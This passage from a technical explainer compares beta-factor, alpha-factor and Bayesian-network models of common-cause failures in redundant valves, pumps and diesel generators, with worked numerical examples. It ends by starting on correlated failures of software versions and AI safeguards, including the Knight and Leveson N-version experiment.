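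For such hidden failures, the analyst replaces the fixed probabilities with failure rates. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) sets the probability that a component with failure rate λ has failed by a chosen time t to 1 − e^(−λt). The network then gives the probability of system failure at t, which the analyst has to average over the test interval.

Running the network once with each valve's average probability gives too low a result, for the same reason that squaring one valve's average PFD does. Three runs are enough for a pair of valves, one just after a test, one halfway through the interval and one just before the next test. Simpson's rule averages their results with weights of 1, 4 and 1. With yearly tests, failure rates of 2.45 × 10⁻⁵ per hour in contaminated fluid and 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour in clean fluid reproduce the averages of 0.1 and 0.004.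 If the fluid stays in the same state for the whole interval, the results are as follows.

| Time since the last test | One valve failed, contaminated fluid | One valve failed, clean fluid | Both valves failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 0.102 | 0.004 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 12 months | 0.193 | 0.008 | 19.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average | 0.100 | 0.004 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The average probability that both valves have failed is almost a third higher than with fixed probabilities, although each valve is as reliable as before. This is because fixed probabilities leave out the time since the last test, which is the same for both valves.

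The timing also affects how a crew should interpret a failure. If they find valve A stuck at the yearly test, the probabilities in the 12-month row apply, and the chance that valve B is also stuck is about 11 per cent, not 5.9 per cent.

If the fluid becomes contaminated partway through the interval, one node for its state is no longer enough. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the nodes for successive periods, such as months, and adds arrows from one period to the next. *RADYBAN* (Bobbio, Codetta Raiteri and colleagues, 2008) describes software that produces such networks from fault trees with time-dependent behaviour. *Dynamic Bayesian Belief Network for long-term monitoring and system barrier failure analysis* (Fam, He and colleagues, 2021) notes that these networks are limited because the state in one period depends only on the period just before it. To model a valve that wears out after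 many months in dirty fluid, the analyst has to add a node for the accumulated wear.

### Converting a fault tree

Many plants already have a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure down through AND and OR gates to the failures of individual components. Portinale and Bobbio convert it to a network with a few rules:

- Each component failure at the bottom of the tree becomes a root node. If the same failure appears in several places, it still gets only one node.
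- Each gate, together with the event above it, becomes one node, with arrows from whatever feeds the gate.
- The table for an AND gate has probability 1 if all its inputs have failed and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, one failed input is enough.
- The table for a "k out of n" gate has probability 1 if at least k inputs have failed. A 2oo3 group of channels needs a gate with k = 2, because it stops working when two channels fail.

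The rule about repeated failures matters most for common causes. Suppose two valves each fail on their own with probability 0.004 and both need a hydraulic unit that fails with probability 0.001. The unit appears in the fault tree once under each valve. A network with a single node for the unit gives a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻³ that both valves fail to close. A network with two nodes for it would give 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, about forty times too low, because the two copies of the unit could fail independently.

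Portinale and Bobbio apply the rules to a programmable controller with three channels, a voter that needs two of them to agree, and two power supplies. The fault tree has 59 minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of component failures that disable the system. One is the failure of the voter alone, and the other 58 are pairs, such as two processors or both power supplies. After 400,000 hours, the calculated probability of system failure is 22 per cent.

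The conversion does not change that number. It does make it easier to ask which component has probably failed once the system is down:

| Component | Failure probability | Failure probability, given that the system has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 17.5% | 38.4% |
| Digital input unit | 10.6% | 17.2% |
| Digital output unit | 9.3% | 20.4% |
| Voter | 2.6% | 11.8% |

Before the failure, an input unit is slightly more likely than an output unit to be faulty. After the failure, an output unit is more likely to be faulty, because each processor also receives signals from the other channels' input units, so one faulty input unit does less harm.

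A network can also use probabilities between 0 and 1 where a fault tree has a fixed gate. Portinale and Bobbio add a spare power supply that other systems share, so it is available only 30 per cent of the time when both main supplies are down. The analyst changes one table entry, the probability that the system fails when both main supplies are down, from 1 to 0.7. The arrows from the contaminated fluid to the valves work the same way, since contamination makes a valve more likely to fail but not certain to.

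### The beta factor as a network

The beta-factor model is itself a small Bayesian network. Let Q be the failure probability of one valve. The network has a single cause, X, with an arrow to each valve. X is present with probability βQ. If it is present, every valve fails, and if it is absent, each valve fails independently with probability (1 − β)Q. The probability of a double failure is then

Pr(both fail) = βQ + (1 − βQ) · ((1 − β)Q)²

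This is the earlier formula for fixed probabilities, except for the factor (1 − βQ), which removes the tiny overlap between the two terms. With Q = 0.0088 and β = 5 per cent, it gives almost the same result as the fluid network, although the tables are very different.

| | Beta-factor network | Hydraulic-fluid network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the shared cause | 0.00044 | 0.05 |
| One valve fails if the cause is present | 1 | 0.1 |
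| One valve fails if the cause is absent | 0.0084 | 0.004 |
| One valve fails, overall | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Both valves fail | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cause present, given that valve A has failed | 5% | 57% |

Distinguishing these two networks by counting single and double failures would take an impractically large number of demands. The network with contamination is more useful in practice, because a technician can look for contamination and remove it before anything fails. Cause X has no name and always disables both valves, so nobody can find it while the valves still work.

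### Several causes and noisy-OR tables

A component with n possible causes of failure, each present or absent, needs a probability table with 2ⁿ rows. Kelly and colleagues connect nine causes to each of two diesel generators, so each generator's table would need 512 rows. No plant has the data to fill these tables, because most of the combinations of causes have never occurred.

Analysts usually avoid this with a noisy-OR table. They give each cause i a probability pᵢ that it disables the component by itself. A further probability p₀, called the leak, covers everything that the network does not name. If the causes act independently, the component survives only if it survives each one that is present:

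Pr(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₀) · Π(1 − pᵢ)

The product runs over the causes that are present, so nine causes need ten numbers instead of 512.

In the hydraulic example, the leak is 0.004, the failure probability in clean fluid. For contamination, p must be 0.0964, because 1 − 0.996 × 0.9036 = 0.1. The 0.1 in the valve's table already includes the leak, so entering it as p would count the leak twice. If a maintenance error disables a valve with probability 0.2 by itself, the noisy-OR table is:

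| Contaminated fluid | Maintenance error | Valve fails |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.004 |
| Yes | No | 0.100 |
| No | Yes | 0.203 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.280 |

The 0.280 in the last row depends on the assumption that neither cause makes the other worse. If the maintenance error leaves a valve with barely enough force to close, a little dirt may stop it, and the true probability could be much higher. In that case, the analyst should enter the probability for that row directly.

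The diesel-generator example also shows why the check in the final step must include double failures. Each of its nine causes is present with a probability between 0.13 and 1.5 per cent, and the leak probability is 0.49 per cent. The strongest cause, a design error, adds only 0.44 percentage points to a generator's failure probability. Each generator therefore fails with a probability of about 0.5 per cent, which is plausible. Both fail with a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, only 2 per cent higher than if they were independent, even though they share all nine causes. Fleming's β of 13.3 per cent for American diesel generators would make a double failure about 25 times as likely. Kelly and colleagues warn that their numbers are only illustrative. A real analysis with tables like these would badly understate the risk, and checking only the failure rate of a single generator would not reveal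 the problem.

### The General Dependency Model

In the fluid example, both valves always have the same fluid. Many causes spread less reliably. A technician who makes a mistake on one pump may or may not repeat it on the next. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *A General Cause Based Methodology*, therefore propose a General Dependency Model with three parameters for each cause:

- Cause condition probability, Q_E: the probability that the cause is present at a component.
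- Coupling factor strength, η: the probability that a cause present at one component has spread to the others as well.
- Fragility, p: the probability that the component fails if the cause is present.

O'Connor and Mosleh cite an aircraft accident that illustrates the difference between η and p. On Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, all three engines failed after losing oil, because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off a part in each one. Coupling strength is the probability that mechanics who omit the seals on one engine also omit them on the others. Fragility is the probability that an engine without seals fails in flight.

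In the network, each cause has one node for a shared occurrence, with probability ηQ_E, and one node per component for a separate occurrence, with probability (1 − η)Q_E. A component fails from the cause with probability pQ_E. If separate occurrences rarely coincide, components A and B both fail from it with probability

Pr(both fail) ≈ ηQ_E · p_A · p_B

Suppose a technician makes a certain mistake on 1 per cent of pumps and, having made it on one pump, repeats it on the second 70 per cent of the time. Each mistake has a 30 per cent chance of disabling the pump. The probability that a given pump fails from this cause is then 0.003, and the probability that both do is 0.00063.

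The components don't have to be alike. If a diesel generator and a pump stand in the same room, a flood reaches both, but each can have its own fragility, so there is no need to decide which failure rate to multiply by β. The General Dependency Model reduces to the beta-factor model when a single cause accounts for all failures, the coupling strength is β and the fragility is 1.

The three parameters are hard to estimate because failure records provide only two quantities, the failure probability of one component, pQ_E, and the fraction of failure events that disable both components of a pair, which is about pη. The table shows three sets of values for the pumps that fit the same records and, for each set, the probability that a third pump exposed to the same shared occurrence fails when the first two have.

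| Fragility p | Cause condition probability Q_E | Coupling strength η | Third pump fails as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.0143 | 1 | 21% |
| 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.21 | 100% |

O'Connor and Mosleh suggest different ways to obtain the missing value for different causes. For human error, an analyst can estimate Q_E or η with a human reliability model. For a faulty procedure that crews use on every component, η is probably close to 1. Sensors may show how often a harmful temperature or humidity occurs, and experts then judge how far it spreads.

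Their main example is a cooling system with two diesel generators and three pumps. Pump 1 shares a maintenance team and a room with both generators and pump 2, but shares its installation procedure only with pump 3. If all the components were independent, the system would fail with probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. With the shared causes, the result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Once pump 1 has failed, the probability depends strongly on the reason:

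| What is known about pump 1 | Probability of system failure |
|---|---|
| It has failed, cause unknown | 3.8% |
| It has failed because of a maintenance error | 5.3% |
| It has failed because of its environment | 3.8% |
| It has failed because of an installation error | 1.4% |

An installation error is less worrying because it threatens only one other pump. If investigators are unsure of the cause, they can enter odds instead. If they rule out the environment and set odds of 70 to 30 for installation over maintenance, the probability is about 2 per cent. O'Connor and Mosleh leave quantifying this network to a later paper, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real cooling systems.

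The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered using the model in its own risk software. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the model was suitable in principle but impractical because of the software, data and modelling it would need. The Commission's database had 434 common-cause events, classified by 16 causes and 11 coupling factors. Only 25 involved diesel generators, far too few for the 176 possible combinations of cause and coupling factor. The causes and coupling factors also did not match one to one, since one cause could spread through several coupling factors. O'Connor's dissertation, *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Dependent Failures*, proposes a new classification that links each category of cause to its coupling factors.

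Ma and colleagues preferred a second model from the dissertation, the partial alpha factor model, which needs no Bayesian network. It calculates the alpha factors separately for each coupling factor i and adds up those that the components actually share:

α_k = Σ γᵢ · α_k,i

Here γᵢ is the share of failure events that could have spread through coupling factor i, and α_k,i is the fraction of those events that disabled k components. If 20 per cent of failures could have spread through a shared room and 10 per cent of those disabled two generators, the room contributes 2 percentage points to α₂. Moving one generator to another room removes that contribution. The model still requires identical components, and with so few events divided among the coupling factors, many estimates depend mainly on the prior.

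### An influence diagram for diesel generators

*Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures* (Zitrou, 2006) extends the Unified Partial Method, which adds up scores for eight defences, and applies the result to the emergency diesel generators of nuclear plants. Zitrou uses an influence diagram, a Bayesian network that can also include decisions and the outcome they are meant to improve. Here the outcome is the rate of common-cause failures.

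Zitrou adds two groups of variables between the defences and the outcome. The first contains the rates of failures from six root causes: design, human error, faults internal to the component, maintenance, procedures and the external environment. The second contains the probabilities that a failure from each root cause spreads through hardware, operational or environmental coupling. How much a root cause contributes to common-cause failures depends on both how often it causes failures and how likely they are to spread. Unlike a single score, the diagram can therefore show whether a defence prevents failures or keeps them from spreading.

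Each defence reduces these rates and probabilities by a proportion instead of a fixed amount. If better training cuts human errors by 30 per cent and better operating arrangements cut them by 20 per cent, the two together leave 56 per cent of the errors (0.7 × 0.8), if they work independently. If they do not, the model includes an extra term for the pair. For example, Zitrou examines how the effect of a better safety culture on human errors depends on how well people understand the system.

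The rates and probabilities are themselves uncertain, so the model gives each one a distribution. For the failure rates it uses gamma distributions, which are easy to update. If a and b are the parameters of the distribution, its mean is a/b, and n failures in T hours change the mean to

(a + n)/(b + T)

If the initial estimate is based on 2 failures in 200,000 hours and the next 50,000 hours pass without a failure, the estimated rate thus falls from 10 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The coupling probabilities have beta distributions, which an analyst can similarly update with counts of failures that did and did not spread. Zitrou designed the variables to fit the categories of an international database of common-cause failures, so that analysts could use its records for these updates.

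Experts chose the arrows in the original structure at a workshop and identified which defences interact. Zitrou then explored using a questionnaire to get the numbers from experts. She concludes that the method is feasible, which does not establish that its failure rates are accurate.

### Dividing a beta factor among categories of cause

*Analysing Dependent Failures in a Bayesian Belief Network* (Konovessis, He and colleagues, 2019) keeps the beta factor and divides it among categories such as environment, maintenance and design. It uses a checklist to adjust the generic values to a particular facility. The paper applies the method to plugging and abandoning a well, because the decommissioning industry has no established database of common-cause failures.

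The figures for shutdown valves from the SINTEF study show how such a division could work. The table splits the recommended β of 12 per cent in proportion to the causes that the study recorded. For a valve with Q = 0.0088, the unnamed cause X becomes three nodes:

| Category | Share of β | Probability of a common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 5.4% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Operation, maintenance and modifications | 4.2% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
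| Environment | 2.4% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 12% | 10.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

If a checklist supports halving the maintenance contribution, the total falls to 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the other two categories stay the same. This is easier than building a full causal network, because the analyst needs only a generic β and a rough split of it among the three categories.

The nodes are still beta-factor causes, however, so each one disables both valves whenever it occurs. "Maintenance" in this network means a maintenance fault that has already disabled both valves, rather than poor maintenance, which an inspector could discover while both still work. To use an inspector's finding, the analyst would need to add a node for maintenance quality and estimate how much poor maintenance raises the probability of a common-cause failure.

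Fam and colleagues extend the idea to several abandoned wells. One contractor often plugs a group of wells in turn, so the same operator may position the casing badly in all of them, which weakens the cement seal. Their network links the wells through shared beta-factor nodes and a model of human error, and represents the ageing of the cement and casing over successive time periods. Experts supplied the probabilities of deterioration from one period to the next. Operators seldom inspect decommissioned equipment after the first monitoring period, so there are few recorded failures to check the results against.

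## Where the two models disagree and how to choose between them

An analyst can set β so that the beta-factor model and a Bayesian network give the same failure probability for two valves. But if the plant then adds a valve, buys better valves or takes a fluid sample, their estimates can differ by a factor of nine or more.

The hydraulic-fluid pair is a convenient test. Contamination, with a probability of 0.05, raises a valve's failure probability from 0.004 to 0.1, and both valves fail with probability 5.15 × 10⁻⁴. For fixed probabilities per demand, the beta-factor model gives

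Pr(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.0088, a β of about 5.1 per cent gives 5.15 × 10⁻⁴. An analyst with enough counts of single and double failures from this plant, and no other data, would estimate the same β. Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps β fixed.

| Change | Failure counted | Beta factor | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both valves | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Third valve added | All three | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 × 10⁻⁴ |
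| Third valve added | At least two of three | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 14.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Failure probability in clean fluid halved | Both valves | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Contamination half as frequent | Both valves | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sample shows contamination | Both valves | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sample rules contamination out | Both valves | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.16 × 10⁻⁴ |

### A third valve

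Under the beta factor, a third valve in series lowers the failure probability by only 13 per cent, because the common-cause contribution stays at 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. In the network, each valve still has a 90 per cent chance of working in contaminated fluid, so a third valve lowers the failure probability about tenfold, to 0.05 × 0.1³, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

Which answer is wrong depends on how contaminated fluid affects the valves. If particles jam each valve more or less independently, the beta-factor result is nine times too high, and a plant that relied on it might reject a useful third valve. If heavy contamination stops every valve and light contamination stops none, the valves don't fail independently in contaminated fluid, and the network's result is too low.

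The network's estimate is also too low if it omits a cause that disables all the valves at once. Suppose a design fault does this with probability 10⁻⁴. Including the fault would raise the probability that two valves both fail by about a fifth, too little to notice in the records, but would triple the probability that three all fail.

The order reverses when the system needs two of its three channels to work. Contamination can then defeat the group by disabling any two valves, and the network gives more than twice the beta-factor result, so neither model is always more cautious. Voting factors reduce both gaps, but the analyst has to choose them. In this network, when two particular valves have failed, the third has also failed in about 10 per cent of cases, whereas the PDS method assumes 30 per cent.

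### Better valves or cleaner fluid

If the plant buys valves that fail half as often in clean fluid, Q falls from 0.0088 to 0.0069. The pair's failure probability then falls by 24 per cent under the beta-factor model and by 2 per cent under the Bayesian network.

A fixed β shrinks the common-cause part along with the rest, as in the earlier example of better valves. In the network, nearly all double failures happen in contaminated fluid, where the new valves are no better than the old ones. To match the network's result, the analyst would have to raise β to 6.7 per cent.

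The difference between the models is reversed for cleaner fluid. Halving the frequency of contamination gives a 30 per cent improvement under the beta-factor model and 48 per cent in the network. An engineer who used a fixed β to compare new valves with a better filter would therefore overrate the valves and underrate the filter.

A fixed β works well when separate and shared causes become rarer together, for instance when a plant improves its maintenance overall. If contamination and failures in clean fluid both become half as frequent, the beta-factor model gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the Bayesian network gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

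The network's estimate of a 2 per cent improvement would be too low if the new valves also failed less often in dirty fluid. If they fail half as often in both clean and dirty fluid, the network gives an improvement of 75 per cent, and the beta-factor model's estimate of 53 per cent is also too low. The analyst should therefore ask the supplier how the valves perform in dirty fluid before using either figure.

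### A fluid sample

If a sample shows contamination, the Bayesian network's probability that both components fail rises to 0.01, about 19 times the average of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the sample rules out contamination, the probability falls to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about a thirtieth of the average. The beta-factor model has no input for the sample, so its estimate stays at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Raising β by hand does not solve the problem. Even with β at 100 per cent, the calculated probability that both valves fail cannot exceed Q, which is 0.0088, while the true probability in contaminated fluid is 0.01. The sample changes the estimated failure probability of each valve. Once the crew knows the state of the fluid, the valves in this network fail independently, so the appropriate β is zero.

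The average of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ is the right figure for a designer who needs a long-run estimate and cannot know what the fluid will be like in three years. A shift manager who has just received a bad sample and must decide whether to keep the plant running needs a figure that takes that sample into account.

The network's low figure is wrong if the sample is unreliable. If the laboratory misses one contaminated sample in ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result still leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of contamination. The figure for the pair is then 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, four times as high as with a perfectly reliable sample.

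### The case against the network

The most serious objection to the Bayesian network is that it assigns zero probability to any shared cause it leaves out. Suppose a maintenance error that nobody thought of disables both valves with probability 5 × 10⁻⁴. The network then gives about half the true probability that both valves fail. After a clean fluid sample, when its estimate is most reassuring, it gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low by a factor of more than thirty. A β estimated from field data would include such errors in proportion to how often they occurred, even if no investigator identified them.

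Kelly and colleagues use the leak term in their diesel-generator network to account for unnamed causes of failure. This only partly solves the problem, because the leak acts on each generator separately. It keeps the estimated failure probability for one generator from being too low, but doesn't account for unnamed causes that affect both.

Critics also object that the conditional probability tables in a Bayesian network are often based on judgement. That judgement can have a large effect on the result even when the analyst knows exactly how often a single valve fails. In the table, Q stays at 0.0088 and the failure probability in clean fluid stays at 0.004, while only the assumed frequency of contamination changes.

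| Assumed frequency of contamination | Failure probability in contaminated fluid that fits | Both valves fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.196 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5% | 0.100 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0.052 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

A misjudgement by a factor of two therefore changes the answer by almost as much. This is a weakness, but β is no more certain: field estimates of it for shutdown valves ranged from 5 to 40 per cent across the six Norwegian installations, and the checklists also rely on judgement. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, add that models such as the beta factor assume that the ratio of common-cause failures to all failures is transferable between plants, and that every cause can spread through the whole group. Because these assumptions do not appear as numbers, analysts seldom have to defend them.

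Finally, a Bayesian network gives an assessor more to check. The beta-factor calculation for a pair has two inputs. The diesel network has 19, even though the two generators are identical: nine probabilities that a cause is present, nine that it disables a generator if present, and one for other causes. The assessor must also judge whether any arrows are wrong or missing.

In return, the assessor can test many of the network's inputs individually, for example by comparing the 5 per cent figure for contamination with several years of fluid samples. No inspection of a single plant can confirm a β of 5 per cent. This advantage disappears if nobody measures what the inputs describe, and a weak assumption can then be harder to spot in a large network than in a single fraction.

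### Assessing a failure that has already happened

Kelly and colleagues, who worked at the Idaho National Laboratory and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wanted causal networks for assessing inspection findings rather than for design. When inspectors find a deficiency at an American nuclear plant, the Commission has to judge how much it raised the risk of core damage. In the group's diesel-generator example, poor maintenance has disabled one generator while the second still works. The analyst needs the probability that the second could have failed too, given the cause of the first failure.

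The analyst treats the failed equipment as failed and gives the equipment that worked some probability of failing, because modeling the event exactly as it happened would give a core damage probability of zero. The analyst should also adjust the common-cause probabilities from their usual values, since the first failure is evidence that a shared cause may be present.

The alpha-factor model, which the Commission uses, allows two answers for a pair with staggered tests. If the analyst judges that the second generator could share the cause, its failure probability is

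α₁²Q + α₂

The probability that a component fails is about α₂ + α₁Q if the other component has failed, and α₁Q if it has not. With an α₂ of 2.2 per cent and a Q of 0.5 per cent, these are 2.7 and 0.5 per cent. Neither figure is specific to poor maintenance, because α₂ averages over all the causes in the records, including floods and design errors.

The beta factor averages over causes, so it is too high for a cause that rarely affects more than one component and too low for one that usually does. It also covers only the redundant group, whereas a Bayesian network can include other pumps and valves that the same maintenance team may have neglected.

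In Kelly and colleagues' network, the second generator's failure probability ranges from 0.62 to 0.95 per cent, depending on what disabled the first, and is highest after a design error. These figures come from the same illustrative inputs as before, so they show only the kind of result a network can produce.

Kelly and colleagues' other reason was that risk assessments had long shown engineers that common causes were important, but not where to direct their efforts. They also listed what was still missing, including a set of causes that covers the organisational deficiencies inspectors find, and a way to link the network to the event trees and fault trees that plants already use.

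### Why the Idaho study chose partial alpha factors

Ma and colleagues at the Idaho National Laboratory compared the General Dependency Model, a Bayesian network, with the partial alpha-factor model, a weighted average of alpha factors for different types of cause. They did the study for the Commission after the nuclear industry complained that the alpha-factor model penalized a plant for a failure from one cause as if every other cause might also be present.

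Ma and colleagues rejected the network for practical reasons. The Commission's risk software, SAPHIRE, could not solve Bayesian networks, and writing a solver for it would have been too expensive. A network for a whole reactor would also be unwieldy, and some of its inputs were not observable.

The partial alpha-factor model worked with the existing fault trees and needed only additional data for events already in them. If the components share every type of cause, the weighted average of the model's separate factors for each cause equals the ordinary alpha factor. The Commission could therefore keep its existing plant models and use the separate factors only to assess an actual failure. For that assessment, the analyst would set the weight of the known cause to 1 and all the others to 0.

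The study shows the calculation with records of diesel generators that failed to start, treating all of them as belonging to pairs:

| Cause group | All failure events | Common-cause events | Partial α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Design | 24 | 1 | 4.2% |
| Environment | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Human | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Other or unknown | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 184 | 4 | 2.2% |

A design error therefore seems twice as likely to spread as a component fault, but the estimate for design rests on one event in 24, which is compatible with a true value from 0.1 to 21 per cent. The classification of that event is also doubtful, because the database codes it as a construction or installation error, and the table of failures lists no diesel failures from that cause.

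The zero for the environment is even less credible. Among the study's records of failures while running, for all component types, 8 of 59 environmental failure events (13.6 per cent) were common-cause events, compared with 1.7 per cent for all causes together. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend combining the counts with a prior expectation.

The study's second example uses invented data for three redundant trains of equipment. After one train has failed from a cause that the others could share, the probability that the whole system fails is 0.95 per cent using the average alpha factors. If the cause is known, the probability is 0.75 per cent for an installation procedure, 1.06 per cent for the environment and 1.12 per cent for maintenance staff, although the study prints the last value ten times too low. If the analyst instead decides that the other trains could not share the cause, the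 common-cause part of the probability falls to 0.0014 per cent. In this example, that decision changes the result by a factor of more than 600, compared with a factor of 1.5 for naming the cause.

The partial model can make a larger difference when components share only some of their coupling factors. In O'Connor and Mosleh's example of a cooling system with three pumps, an ordinary alpha-factor model would give every pair an α₂ of 4.0 per cent. The partial model gives 3.9 per cent for pumps 1 and 2, which share a maintenance team and a room, and 0.1 per cent for pumps 1 and 3, which share only an installation procedure. The example's inputs are hypothetical. O'Connor and Mosleh also concede that most problems of the alpha-factor model remain, because the partial model relies on the same kind of ratio.

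Later experience with the causal model has been discouraging. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who now call it the causal alpha factor model, plan no further research on it. They recommend using separate alpha factors for pumps, valves, generators and other component types instead, even for assessing actual failures. The causal factors mix data from dissimilar components, and the database's categories often do not match the deficiencies that inspectors find. New data are also becoming scarce, with American plants recording about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 but only about three a year from 2017 to 2020.

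*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026), an industry review, reaches similar conclusions about the data. It describes a pump that fails in high humidity after a steam leak. The humidity reached the controls because maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly. The database accepts only one cause, so the analyst has to choose between the environment and the maintenance error. Wishart and colleagues also found events with one cause in the common-cause record and another in the records of the individual failures. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and they consider these estimates too uncertain to use.

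A Bayesian network would have the same problems if an analyst filled its tables from the same database. But a network for one plant can use fluid samples, maintenance audits and temperature records, which a national database of failures does not contain.

### Named causes plus a residual beta

An analyst can combine the two models by putting the causes with good evidence into a network and representing the rest with a residual β. The residual is one more node in the diagram and works like the unnamed cause X in the beta-factor network.

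Wishart and colleagues support part of this approach. Among failures from extreme environmental stress, α₂ is 21.9 per cent, about ten times the average for all causes. They argue that analysts should take such failures out of the general common-cause data and model them as consequences of the event that produces them, such as debris blocking a plant's cooling-water intake. Ma and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a risk model should show explicitly how a digital control system affects the equipment that depends on it.

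A generic β already includes failures from the cause that the network models separately, so the analyst has to remove those failures from the general data before adding β to the network. Suppose an analyst uses SINTEF's recommended β of 12 per cent for the shutdown valves, and contamination was as common at the plants behind that figure as it is in the network. Adding the full β to the network would then count contamination twice.

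| Calculation | Both valves fail |
|---|---|
| Generic β of 12% alone | 11.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Network with contamination alone | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Network plus the full β of 12% | 15.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Network plus a residual β of 6.9% | 11.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The double count makes the result 41 per cent too high. It also raises the failure probability of a single valve from 0.88 to 0.99 per cent, so the analyst can easily detect the mistake by checking that figure.

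The analyst corrects this by choosing the residual cause's probability so that the network reproduces the generic result for a pair. Here that probability is 6.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 6.9 per cent of Q. The analyst must also subtract it from each valve's own failure probability, so the 0.004 for clean fluid splits into about 0.0034 for separate failures and 0.0006 for the residual cause.

An analyst who has event counts can make the subtraction directly in the data. The Idaho study's records of components that failed while running contain 1,657 failure events, of which 28 were common-cause events. Eight of the 28 had environmental causes. If the model represents the environment separately, the residual covers only the other 20, so it falls from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent of all failure events.

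The amount to subtract is the named cause's contribution at the plants whose data were used to estimate the generic β. Suppose this plant filters its fluid better and has contamination only 2.5 per cent of the time. With the residual unchanged, the failure probability for the pair is 8.7 × 10⁻⁴. If the analyst instead subtracted this plant's smaller contribution, the residual would rise to offset the reduction, and the total would still be 11.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate would not reflect the better filtering.

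Analysts can rarely tell from the records how much contamination contributed to a published β. When they can't, they can calculate with both a low and a high residual. Using the full β is pessimistic but may be acceptable if the design still meets its target.

The residual also limits how far a reassuring observation can lower the estimate. With contamination ruled out, the combined model gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the pair, almost forty times the result from the network alone. The higher figure is the better answer to the objection about missing causes, since a clean fluid sample does not rule out design faults or a wrongly adjusted valve. For three valves, the residual still needs a voting factor, because without one the model assumes that every residual common-cause failure disables all three.

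### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the decision that the calculation has to support, and on whether anyone can obtain evidence about individual causes.

| Situation | Suitable method | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar channels at the design stage, with no unusual shared cause | Beta factor | A failure rate and a β from comparable equipment |
| Three or more similar channels | Beta factor with voting factors, or alpha factors | Some data on how often failures reach a third channel |
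| Deciding whether to remove a particular cause, such as dirty fluid | Combined method | How often the cause is present, and what it does to each channel |
| One channel has failed and the cause is known | Combined method, or partial alpha factors if there are enough events | Records of similar causes, and an inspection of the other channels |
| Unlike channels, or a cause that crosses system boundaries | Combined method | The effect of the cause on each type of equipment |

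For an ordinary pair of valves, a Bayesian network usually adds work without improving the estimate. Both models need a figure for double failures, and the analyst will probably take it from the same field data. The network is worthwhile when somebody can measure the shared cause named in it and would act on the result.

A network without a residual is suitable for learning how a system might fail, but seldom for claiming a low failure probability. Before accepting such a claim, an assessor should calculate how rare a missing cause would have to be for the claim to hold. With three valves, the fluid network gives a failure probability of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ (SIL 4), while the beta-factor model gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3). An unlisted cause that disabled all three valves on one demand in 20,000 would move the network's result out of the SIL 4 band. At one demand a year, no plant could rule out such a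 cause from its own records.

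## How often software versions and AI safeguards fail on the same cases

Software failures are systematic, so they depend on the cases the software has to handle rather than on wear or dirt. Two programs fail together when both mishandle the same case, as do two AI safeguards that check the same request. For safeguards, the relevant measure is the joint miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that every safeguard in a set fails to stop.

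### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Several teams separately write versions of a program from the same specification, all the versions run on every input, and a voter selects the majority's answer. Early reliability claims relied on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that the screening would not remove the same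 faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs for each case with those of a reference program.

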